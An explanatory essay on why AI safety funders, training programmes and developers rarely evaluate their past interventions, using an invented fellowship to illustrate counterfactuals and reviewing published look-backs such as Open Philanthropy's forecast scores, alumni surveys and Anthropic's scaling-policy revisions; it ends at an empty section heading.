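# Why AI safety institutions rarely evaluate their own past interventions

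## What counts as evaluating a past intervention

AI safety institutions are organisations that work to reduce the harm advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause, which ranges from helping people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks to humans losing control of AI systems. They pay for research, train people, write safety policies and test AI models. Retrospective (or ex-post) evaluation is a systematic judgement, made afterwards, of what such an effort achieved. How rarely AI safety institutions do this depends heavily on what counts as evaluation, since the practice is common if a page of success stories is enough.

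Funders are one kind of AI safety institution, and they work mainly through grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the field's largest philanthropic funders. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, offered money for research, training and mentorship programmes, and organisations' general running costs. Grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists a fund that makes smaller grants, of $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. That fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity.

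Safety teams at developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train models to refuse dangerous requests and build systems that monitor for misuse. They also write frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a voluntary document that ties safeguards to what a model can do. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models, fund research and advise ministers, while legislatures pass laws.

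A grant round, a training programme, a safety policy, a law and a testing exercise are all interventions. The term comes from public policy. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluation for British officials, uses it for anything intended to elicit change.

### What people mistake for it

Development agencies have spent decades agreeing on terms for this work. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines an ex-post evaluation as one done after an intervention has ended, immediately or later, to find the reasons for success or failure and draw conclusions for other work. Many AI safety interventions never end in that sense, as when a company revises its safety policy and carries on. These can instead be evaluated after a version of the policy, a cohort of trainees or a grant period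 ends.

Evaluation covers more than past interventions, and can start before an intervention does. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes the latest revision of the government's evaluation guidance as a move from "measuring what happened" towards learning in real time. Faster feedback suits a field that changes by the month. But under the revised guidance, an intervention that has been through rounds of testing and adjusting still needs a robust evaluation as a whole later.

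In AI, "evaluation" usually means measuring what a model can or will do, which is more clearly called "model testing". A tester who finds that a model can write working attack code has learned something about the model, but nothing yet about any effort to make it safer. Model testing is also an intervention, and an institute can do it skillfully without ever evaluating its effects. To evaluate them, the institute would have to ask whether its tests led developers to fix a flaw or delay a release when they otherwise would not have.

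While a programme runs, monitoring tracks whether planned activities and milestones happen. In the UK government's guidance, monitoring answers the question "Did we do what we said we would do?", and evaluation examines whether the intervention worked, for whom and why. Evaluators draw much of their data from monitoring records. But a training programme can meet its monitoring targets by filling every place on time and within budget, and still have no effect.

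A compliance audit compares conduct with a rule. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test its safety policy required, on schedule. The policy could still have made no difference, because the company would have run those tests anyway or because the tests miss the main danger. The OECD/IsDB glossary also includes performance audits, which cover relevance, efficiency and effectiveness and come close to evaluation, so the word "audit" in a report's title is a poor guide to whether the report evaluates anything.

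Annual reviews that list achievements are harder to classify, because they do look back at real results. Manifund, a platform on which chosen individuals hand out donors' money, took this approach when it raised funds for its next round of AI safety grants. Its *Regranting in 2026* highlights $143,000 that four of these individuals gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus grew, merged with Resolution, and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest that funder had made in AI safety. Manifund argues that giving is hits-based, so "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program".

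Hits-based giving means funding many long shots in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. The best grants do produce most of the value under that strategy, so it is sensible to start with them. But Timaeus might have found its first $143,000 elsewhere, perhaps a few months later, and a list of successes doesn't show whether it would have. The $160 million is evidence that another funder thought highly of the merged organisation, but it doesn't establish what the research does for safety.

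Reviews of a single incident have a narrower purpose. They trace a failure back to its causes and can show why a safeguard broke in that case. Because they happen only after something goes wrong, they cannot show how often the same safeguard held or whether it was worth the resources it required.

### An invented fellowship

Suppose a funder spends £1.8 million on a fellowship that prepares 60 people for careers in AI safety. The fellowship and all its figures are invented.

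The funder has a theory of change, a stated series of steps by which it expects its money to achieve the goal. In this theory, training gives the fellows skills and contacts. Employers then hire them into safety jobs, where they do useful work. Developers and governments act on that work, and the risk from AI falls. Any step can fail, and the later ones are much harder to observe than the first two.

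The output is what the programme produced, which is 60 trained people. The outcome is what changed afterwards, which is that 45 of the 60 (75%) hold safety jobs 18 months later. Dividing £1.8 million by 45 gives a cost of £40,000 per person in a safety job. That figure might appeal to a fundraiser, but it doesn't complete the evaluation.

That figure is accurate only if none of the 45 would have found a safety job without the fellowship. What would have happened without it is the counterfactual. Nobody can observe this, but the funder can estimate it from a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. The selectors narrowly turned down another 60 applicants, and 18 months later 36 of them (60%) also hold safety jobs. If the fellows would have done equally well on their own, 36 of them would have had such jobs anyway. The impact, the part of the change that the fellowship caused,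 is therefore about 9 people, and the cost per added person is £200,000.

Most of the gap between 45 and 9 is a selection effect, meaning a difference in results caused by whom the programme chose rather than what it did for them. The fellowship picked able people who were already heading for the field. Near misses are a fairer comparison than all rejected applicants, many of whom had little chance of a safety job. But if the selectors have any skill, the fellows were already slightly stronger than the near misses, and the true gain is below 9.

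Other errors could make the estimated gain too low. Some of the near misses may have joined a rival programme. The comparison would then show what this fellowship adds to a field that already has others, and understate what it adds compared with no training at all. Rejected applicants who left AI safety may also ignore the fellowship's survey, which would make the 60% too high and the estimated gain too low.

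Displacement also matters because employers have a limited number of posts. If 3 of the 9 took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the field has gained 6 people at a cost of £300,000 each.

With groups this small, chance could also account for some or all of the gap. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.75 × 0.25/60 + 0.60 × 0.40/60), or about 8.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval around the 15-point gap runs from roughly −2 to +32 points, or from one person fewer to 19 more. The best single estimate is nine more people, but data from one cohort cannot rule out that the fellowship added nobody.

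The result also depends on when outcomes are measured. The OECD/IsDB definition of additionality, the extra that an intervention brings, includes things that happen sooner as well as things that would not have happened at all. A fellowship that gets people into jobs a year earlier might show a large gain after six months and a small one after 18, so a funder that chooses the date after seeing the results can choose which gain to report.

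"Impact" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The OECD/IsDB glossary reserves "impacts" for higher-level and longer-term effects, which for the fellowship would mean a lower risk from AI. The fellowship's impact in that sense is unknown, because the funder has traced its effects only as far as employment. In the narrower, causal sense, its impact is the 9 people, which can be measured.

### How strong the evidence is

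The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, a supplement to the *Magenta Book*, sorts research designs by how firmly they tie a change to its cause. Applied to the fellowship, and with participants' own reports added at the weak end, the order from weakest to strongest looks like this:

| Evidence | What the funder would do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own reports | Ask fellows whether the programme got them their jobs | Fellows have to guess at their own counterfactual, and may want to please the funder |
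| Before-and-after comparison | Count fellows in safety jobs before the programme and 18 months later | A hiring boom over the same months looks like an effect of the fellowship |
| Comparison group | Compare fellows with similar people who did not take part | The two groups may have differed from the start |
| Natural cut-off | Compare applicants who scored just above and just below the admission line | Few people sit near the line, and the result may not hold for those far from it |
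| Randomisation | Draw lots among applicants who all meet the standard | Small numbers leave wide uncertainty, and losers of the draw may train elsewhere |

Randomisation is the strongest design because it evens out unknown differences as well as known ones. A comparison group's ranking depends on how it was formed. The UK government counts a well-matched group as a strong design, in the same class as a cut-off, and a poorly matched one as weak. In the table, cut-offs rank slightly higher than well-matched groups because the evaluator knows exactly what rule divided the applicants. An intermediate option is to compare results with a forecast of what would have happened without the intervention, which is only as reliable as the forecast.

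A before-and-after comparison has its uses, but under the official advice, evaluators should not report it as an impact evaluation unless they have a strong reason to rule out other influences. They will seldom have such a reason in AI safety, where hiring, funding and the models all change within 18 months.

Much of the field cannot use the stronger designs. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the parent department of the AI Security Institute, explains why in its evaluation strategy (DSIT, 2025). Science funders back the proposals most likely to succeed, so few equivalent projects go unfunded for comparison. Samples are small, benefits can take decades, and discoveries build on one another until nobody can tell which grant led to which result. All of this applies to AI safety grants. A company's safety policy or a national law is even harder to evaluate, because there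 is only one of each and it usually applies to everyone at once.

The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* includes a theory-based approach for cases where a counterfactual is not feasible. Evaluators test the reasoning behind an intervention by checking each link in its theory of change against rival explanations, which takes considerable time and money. For example, an institute might report a flaw to a developer, whose records show that its own staff had missed the flaw and fixed it the following week. Even without a control group, that single case is decent evidence about what would have happened if the institute had not reported the flaw.

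Evaluation usually costs little compared with the programme itself. DSIT expects it to cost about 1 to 10% of a programme's budget, with more spent when more is at stake. For the hypothetical fellowship, that would be £18,000 to £180,000, which is less than the £200,000 cost of one added person.

### A four-part yardstick

Four conditions separate a full retrospective evaluation from its lookalikes:

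1. Someone wrote the aim down before the results came in.
2. The reviewers measured outcomes and not only outputs.
3. They made some comparison with the counterfactual, even a rough one.
4. The institution published the findings, failures included, and used them.

Without the first condition, a reviewer can pick out whatever went well from everything that happened. The fellowship shows why the second and third are needed. The fourth requires both publication and use because each is weak alone. An institution can publish a finding and ignore it, or act on a finding that nobody else hears about. Evidence of use would be a changed decision, or a decision to continue that the institution justifies with specific results.

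An evaluation can meet each condition more or less fully, and not every intervention deserves the same effort. Under the UK government's guidance, the strongest candidates for a substantial evaluation are interventions that are costly, high-profile or highly uncertain, or that offer a lot to learn from. A frontier developer's main safety policy arguably meets all four criteria, whereas a $5,000 travel grant meets none.

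Two cases are hard to classify. In the first, a company's safety team writes down what a new safeguard should prevent, leaves it switched off for a random share of users, and counts harmful outputs in both groups. The counts turn out equal, so the team scraps the safeguard, and nobody outside the company learns of it. This is a real evaluation, and it meets the first three conditions and half of the fourth. It would be wrong to say that the company never checks its own work. But other developers may keep using the same useless safeguard, and outsiders have only the company's word that the review took place. The evaluation therefore counts as learning by the company but adds nothing to the public record. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since details of a failed safeguard can help attackers. The UK government's rule for its own evaluations, "as open as possible and as closed as necessary",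 would still let the company publish the question it asked, the method and the general result.

In the second case, a grant-maker publishes an essay, without any data, admitting that several past grants were mistakes and explaining what she would now do differently. She has published her failures and may have acted on them, and if the original grant write-ups stated their aims, she also meets the first condition. But she has not measured outcomes or compared them with anything, so her essay is testimony, which is useful for deciding what to check but is weak evidence about which grants worked. The director of the invented fellowship, writing a similar essay, would regret the 15 fellows who found no safety job and take pride in the 45 who did, although about 36 of those 45 would have found one anyway.

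## Grants and training programmes reviewed after the fact

A funder that writes down what it expects from each grant and later checks the results can produce a better review than an essay without data. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, did this on a large scale.

### Open Philanthropy's scored forecasts

Open Philanthropy staff who recommended a grant wrote an internal case for it, with an optional table of predictions, each with a probability and, ideally, a date. One prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another was an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Prieto (2022) reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* how such forecasts had turned out across the whole organisation. Its grants ranged from AI risk to farm animal welfare,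 so the pooled results don't directly measure how well staff predicted the outcomes of AI safety grants.

By 16 March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had scored 743 of those as true or false and left 115 unassessed, for instance because the wording was too vague or the answer would have taken too long to find. The other 487 were overdue for scoring.

The staff's 743 scored predictions had an average Brier score of 0.217. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The staff's score was about 13% lower than the 0.250 they would have received for answering 50% every time. Untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment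 Project, a forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, though they answered different questions and could revise their answers.

For a workshop that June, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The calculation groups forecasts that had similar probabilities. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the share of that group that came true. It was 0.004, so the forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share for all forecasts. It measures how well the staff separated likely events from unlikely ones, and it is subtracted from the total because a higher value is better. Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share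 of all forecasts that came true. Here 382 of 743 did, so b is about 0.51 and base uncertainty is 0.250. This term depends on the questions, not on the forecaster's skill.

A forecaster could have achieved almost perfect calibration by saying 51% about everything, but those forecasts would not have helped anyone choose between grants. To be useful, forecasts need resolution, which means separating events that happen from events that don't. The staff scored 0.037 for resolution out of a possible 0.250, the same as if they had sorted the predictions into two equal groups, one in which 69% came true and one in which 31% did. Prieto noted that most forecasts took only seconds or minutes to produce.

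| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The staff were overconfident in their predictions above 90%, of which only five of eight came true. With so few cases, Prieto's method puts the true rate between about 35% and 83%, but even the top of that range is below 90%. The predictions between 50% and 80% matter more because there are 324 of them. Events that the staff called 50–60% likely happened 64% of the time, and events they called 70–80% likely happened 69% of the time, so a manager who read "75%" in a grant write-up learned hardly more than one who read "55%". The staff were better at predicting what would not happen, and the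 159 predictions at 30% or below account for just over half of the total resolution.

The person who wrote a prediction usually scored it too, because that person was the one in touch with the grantee. Prieto acknowledged that staff might, without noticing, pick easy events or settle ambiguous cases in their own favour. He considered bringing in outsiders but worried about confidentiality, their lack of background knowledge, and grantees who might resent their demands. Another weakness is that 487 predictions, more than a third of those that had come due, were still unscored. They are not a random sample, since many belong to active grants that staff would score only at renewal. If they averaged 0.250, the overall figure would rise to about 0.230.

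As an evaluation of grants, the exercise easily meets the first of the four conditions, an aim written down before the results. It does not address the third, a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A prediction that a grantee will hire two analysts can come true even if another donor would have paid for them without the grant. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's internal guide to forecasting, accepted that staff might never learn whether a grant caused a success, but argued that they could at least check whether their predictions had come true. There is little evidence that anyone used the scores. Prieto saw no improvement in accuracy over time, and some of his colleagues thought the predictions had too little bearing on decisions to be worth writing.

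In June 2026, Coefficient Giving's website still had Prieto's post with the March 2022 figures. The funder has apparently not published a new organisation-wide score since it changed its name.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

Forecast scores measure a grant-maker's foresight but not how well the grants went. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere examined how well one fund's grants had gone. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI, and backs many individuals and speculative projects. Sempere reviewed its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

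| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. He found it disappointing but said it might be about right for a fund that makes risky grants in the hope of a few big successes. By count, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. If all six obscure grants had also done that well, the share would be 74%.

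That wide range comes from his method. For each grantee he briefly searched Google and two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and he contacted very few people. At first he took an empty search as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The six grants on which he found little made up a quarter of the grants he reviewed and 36% of their value. He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. Across all 28 grants, he reached no verdict on 48% of the money.

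Sempere published only two of his case reviews, to spare the grantees, though he showed the rest to some of the fund's managers. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In the two years after the grant, Miles released nine videos, which averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view. He pointed out that the fund deserved only part of the credit because Miles also had income from his audience, and that even 30 cents a view would be cheap. This rough counterfactual took him a couple of sentences. A web search couldn't show whether any viewers went on to do useful work. The other review covered a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, and its main evidence was the organiser's account that the money had kept the centre open until 2020.

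Sempere's review partly meets each of the yardstick's conditions. The fund had published reasons for most of these grants, but Sempere decided afterwards what "expected" meant. He wrote that he was surprised neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review. The fund later said it had commissioned review work and was unhappy with the result.

In 2023, Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, assessed the fund as part of a check on several grant-makers. Its researchers judged the fund's applicants and basic selection process to be good, but they criticised its slow replies to applicants and wanted it to record its reasons for grants better and more often. They still recommended the fund to donors because they knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks. They had limited access to information, partly because nobody had set up the fund with this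 kind of evaluation in mind.

The assessors asked whether the fund was a good place for the next donation, a question about process and prospects. They did not establish what earlier grants had caused. The poor records they complained of would also make this harder for anyone else to establish, since a reviewer needs to know what a grant was for. According to *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can had not completed a newer assessment since 2023, but a new one was among its next priorities.

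### Smaller look-backs, and one from global health

Manifund later cited the success of the research organisation Timaeus in its fundraising, but it had earlier published a more candid account of the same grants. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, published when Manifund announced its grant-makers for 2025, Richardson reviewed three grants that he considered great. He had recently joined the staff and called his judgements "low-confidence hot takes". He thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, but that Manifund's early money let it start several months sooner. The founder of Timaeus also described the head start in months. A few months may be very valuable, but claiming to have sped up an organisation's start is a much smaller claim than saying it would not otherwise exist.

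Richardson's other two cases rest on weaker comparisons. Manifund's grant-makers gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, whose subscribers then rose from 26,000 to 51,000. Public interest in Chinese AI was also rising, so it is unclear how much the grant contributed. The third grant, of $9,000, helped pay for the 2024 edition of a survey of AI safety research. Richardson recorded that it attracted about half as many reader votes as the first edition, that a planned report for policymakers never appeared, and that one of its two funders was less enthusiastic than he was. Including these details makes his review more credible, but he picked the three grants because he liked them, so they are not evidence of how the typical grant fared.

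Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has given away about $3 million in two rounds of ACX Grants, most of it outside AI safety. He tried to cover every grant in his 2025 review, *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, which gathered news of 73 grants, mostly in the grantees' own words. At least 17 grantees did not reply that year, and he could find no news of two of them. He acknowledged when he thought he had misjudged a grant. For example, he concluded that he should have foreseen the failure of a project on open-source vaccines.

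He also drew lessons for choosing grants. When he had liked an idea but could not see how it would eventually produce results, his doubts had usually proved right. Lobbying groups impressed him most, including Good Ancestors, which gave evidence on AI safety to the Australian Senate. But he suspected that lobbyists might be better than scientists at sounding successful, which is the basic problem with grantees' reports on their own work.

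Some of the ACX grants can't be clearly judged as successes or failures. One team was funded to build software that checks the design of drug trials, made real progress, and then switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 appeared. Alexander approved of the switch. Without an aim set beforehand, the grant can count as a failure because the software went unused, or as a success because the team moved to a cause he values more. Alexander also estimated the overall value of the grants. Companies that began with his grants were worth about $50 million, and an early investor would typically own 5% of that, or $2.5 million. Since about a fifth of the grants went to would-be companies, he assumed the remaining, charitable grants were worth another $10 million. He offered this estimate only as a sanity check, and much of the $50 million came from one company.

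Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (August 2026) reviews an open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers, mostly outside AI. Staff had given a 25% chance to receiving more than 40 applications, and they received 474. That forecast earns a Brier score of 0.56, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned. They had also expected to spend about $5 million and awarded $13.1 million. They concluded that they had underestimated the field, and said they would advertise more widely next time. The review is honest and useful, but it covers the call rather than the results of the grants, which had only just gone out. The reported return of about 5,500 times the money is therefore a model's projection. Staff promised to share more as results arrive, and were considering clearer standards for how grantees track outcomes.

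GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, shows how a funder can review its own grants publicly. It scores its forecasts, and in 2025 it began comparing the results of large grants with its expectations. In the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell staff discussed New Incentives, a charity that pays Nigerian families small sums to vaccinate their infants. The charity had turned out to be about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell predicted. It had spread its fixed costs over more people as it grew, its managers had found cheaper ways to work, and the Nigerian currency had lost value, so each donated dollar bought more.

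A look-back of this kind is valuable for later decisions because it separates the causes of the unexpected result. Lower running costs may persist and may be possible elsewhere, whereas a fall in the currency was luck. GiveWell could do this because it had started with a numerical estimate in units whose meaning hadn't changed. An AI safety funder has no agreed unit for reduced risk, but it could still record how many hires or months of acceleration it expected for its money, and later explain any difference from the result.

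### Training programmes

Training programmes have an outcome that is easier to count, since their graduates either work in AI safety or do not. Donors have put at least $70 million into them. In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside the field audited 17 of these programmes, using AI to search for what each had published and then checking every figure against the live page. The results were stark:

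- None had published a comparison group of any kind, whether rejected applicants, matched people or a random draw.
- None had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began.
- One had published a full cost per outcome.
- Two had given the response rate for the survey behind their claims.
- Two had printed caveats about method next to their headline figure.

Nearly all the programmes reject most of their applicants and keep their scores and contact details. Each could therefore compare its participants with applicants it narrowly rejected, as the invented fellowship did. In January 2024 Chris Clay, who had collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, publicly asked for an estimate of how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. The auditor found no sign that anyone had made one.

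Some of the strongest claims appeared in recruitment and fundraising material. LASR Labs reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and the Talos Fellowship gave its 70% figure (58 of 83) only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, claimed that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such roles or explain how it calculated the figure.

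*2022 AI alignment course impact* describes how BlueDot Impact followed up all 342 people it had offered a place on the course. Staff searched for each person online and sent out a survey in early 2024. They found 123 working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to enter the field, so BlueDot claimed full credit only for most of the other 20, who had shown no such interest. The course cost about £440 a student, or roughly £150,000 in total. That is £1,400 for each newcomer, but at least £7,500 for each person who would not otherwise have entered the field. Using what applicants wrote beforehand is a clever check that takes little work, but it cannot replace a comparison group, because the field grew quickly over those two years and some of the 20 might have come across it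 by another route.

ARENA, which teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, judged its fourth course against four stated success criteria. It reported that the 33 participants rated their enjoyment at 9.1 out of 10, but this rating is of little use for predicting what they did next.

MATS, a research fellowship that matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, has published more data than most. It surveyed its alumni for an October 2024 report, and 46% replied. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Of respondents, 78% thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers makes the result look stronger than it is, because "possibly" is a weak claim.

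MATS's selectivity is a more basic problem. For the summer 2026 cohort, it made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants. A survey of fellows includes no equally able people who missed the training, so even with a better response rate, the replies couldn't be used to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of selection. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

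MATS's later work suggests that selection affects how much its alumni publish. In May 2026, MATS analysed applications and results from five cohorts to improve how it picks fellows (MATS, 2026). In one part of the analysis, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, reviewers' ratings of applicants' publication records helped predict who would publish after the programme. People who had published before tended to publish again, so a count of alumni papers reflects both this tendency and the training.

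The same project includes an analysis of a 2025 alumni survey with 123 replies. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treated the answers as an upper bound on its impact. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills can increase the total amount of good research, while a stronger CV may only help someone displace another candidate.

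The most thorough outside assessment covers AI Safety Camp, one of the least-funded programmes, which puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* and published it in full. Only 24 former participants, about 10% of the total, answered the survey, so the researchers also traced the careers of all 101 people they could study from three earlier camps, whether or not those people had replied.

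Of the 101 people, 21 had published nothing on AI safety before the camp but published something afterwards, not counting their camp projects. The researchers then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might have published on AI safety without the camp. That left 8 people, or 7.9%. In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal to their start in the field. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share is 4 of 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research's final estimate was 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

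Based on that rate, a camp with 100 participants and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000 would cost between $6,000 and $60,000 per new researcher. The evaluators' middle estimates were $12,000 and $30,000. These figures assume that a large future camp would convert people at the same rate as three past camps that averaged about 34 people each. With only 8 cases among 101 people, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The evaluators acknowledged that the camp attracts people who already care about AI safety, so some of the 8 might have entered the field without it. However, counting publications misses anyone who moved into safety work but published nothing.

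These reviews also claim some of the same successes. Apollo Research appears in both the MATS report and the AI Safety Camp assessment, which describes it as a project on which camp alumni worked together. Manifund counts Timaeus as a success, and Timaeus's founder credited MATS with speeding up the research idea behind it by more than a year. Each claim may be fair, since several programmes can help the same people, but a donor who added up the credit across programmes would count these organisations more than once.

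ML4Good, which runs short training courses, soon published an impact assessment in response to the audit. According to its staff, they had chosen their outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the courses ran. They reported the response rate, tried to adjust for alumni who had not replied, and included caveats and a full cost per outcome. They had no comparison group but planned to try for one with the next cohort.

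### The reviews against the yardstick

| Review | Aim written first | Outcomes measured | Counterfactual | Published and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's forecasts (Prieto) | Yes, with probabilities | Partly, among many milestones | None | Totals published; little sign of use |
| Long-Term Future Fund (Sempere) | Partly, in grant write-ups | Whatever a search turned up | Rough, in a published example | Totals and two cases published; some managers found it useful |
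| Manifund's grants (Richardson) | Partly | For three chosen grants | Rough, in months gained | Published while raising money |
| ACX Grants (Astral Codex Ten) | Loosely | Grantees' own reports | Seldom | Published, failures included; lessons for later choices |
| Careers funding call (Coefficient Giving) | Yes, for applications and budget | Too early | None | Published; wider advertising planned |
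| New Incentives (GiveWell) | Yes, as a numerical estimate | Yes | Part of the estimate | Published, with causes of the gap |
| 2022 course (BlueDot Impact) | Not known | Yes, jobs after two years | Applicants' earlier plans | Published |
| Alumni surveys (MATS) | No | For those who replied | Alumni's opinions | Published; informs selection |
| AI Safety Camp (Arb Research) | No | Yes, first publications | Judged case by case | Published in full |
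| ML4Good's assessment | Before the survey only | Yes | No comparison group | Published after the audit |

None of the AI safety reviews meets all four conditions. They are weakest on the counterfactual, and reviewers who attempted one relied on someone's judgement about particular people or projects. The best attempts, for AI Safety Camp and BlueDot's 2022 course, took small budgets and at most a few weeks of searching, so expense can't explain every missing comparison.

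### Reviews that funders have kept private

The public record understates how much checking goes on. In the discussion that followed the audit, a leader of MATS wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but had never shared the investigations publicly. He has an interest in how people see his programme, but he is well placed to know, because a funder could hardly have studied MATS in such detail without its help. He also guessed that the funder had done the same for its other large grantees.

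If he is right about MATS, a large funder does review some of its biggest grants, and the claim that such institutions rarely evaluate their past work holds only for evaluation that outsiders can see. These private reviews may not measure what the grants achieved, because a grant-maker deciding on a renewal needs to know whether the next grant is a better use of money than the alternatives, and can judge that without estimating what the last one caused. Outsiders cannot tell whether the MATS investigations used a comparison group, or whether their findings ever changed the size of a grant.

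ML4Good's staff had already written a private impact assessment for a funding application, and one critical blog post was enough to get them to publish it.

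## Company safety policies reviewed by the companies that wrote them

When a developer changes its published safety policy, outsiders can compare the two versions and ask for reasons. Anthropic has twice explained changes to its responsible scaling policy by reviewing how the earlier version had worked.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic was to bring in a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for more capable models, including any that could help people with fairly modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

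The first review, in October 2024, was close to a compliance audit. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had not followed the letter of its rules. For example, it finished one round of model testing three days late. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses created more than minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Sixteen months later, Anthropic considered what the policy had achieved.

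### Four expected effects

When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, it set out the original theory of change and judged how each part had turned out. The policy was supposed to make staff build safeguards faster by getting them to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It was also supposed to lead other companies to adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws. When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic planned to use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act too. It expected that some later safeguards, such as protection against state-backed attackers, would probably be beyond any single company, but hoped that governments would by then see the danger and help to coordinate.

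Anthropic counted the first two parts as successes. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its staff built classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These are separate models that screen what users type and what the main model writes. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and considered their cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

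The other two parts had mostly failed. Thresholds had done little to create agreement about risk, and governments had moved slowly while political attention shifted to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic concluded that it might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

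Anthropic blamed part of the failure on a "zone of ambiguity", in which testers can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, as the policy had assumed they could. A model that fails a quick test of biological knowledge is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. A pass removes that evidence of low risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes more than the knowledge tested. Anthropic's models now pass most such tests, and slower studies, including a laboratory trial that newer models made out of date, have not settled how high the risk is.

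Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. That is a reasonable precaution for one company, but "we can no longer rule out danger" is a weak argument for asking a rival or a government to accept similar burdens. The problem also arises outside biology. Two weeks before the new policy came out, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

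### Karnofsky's account

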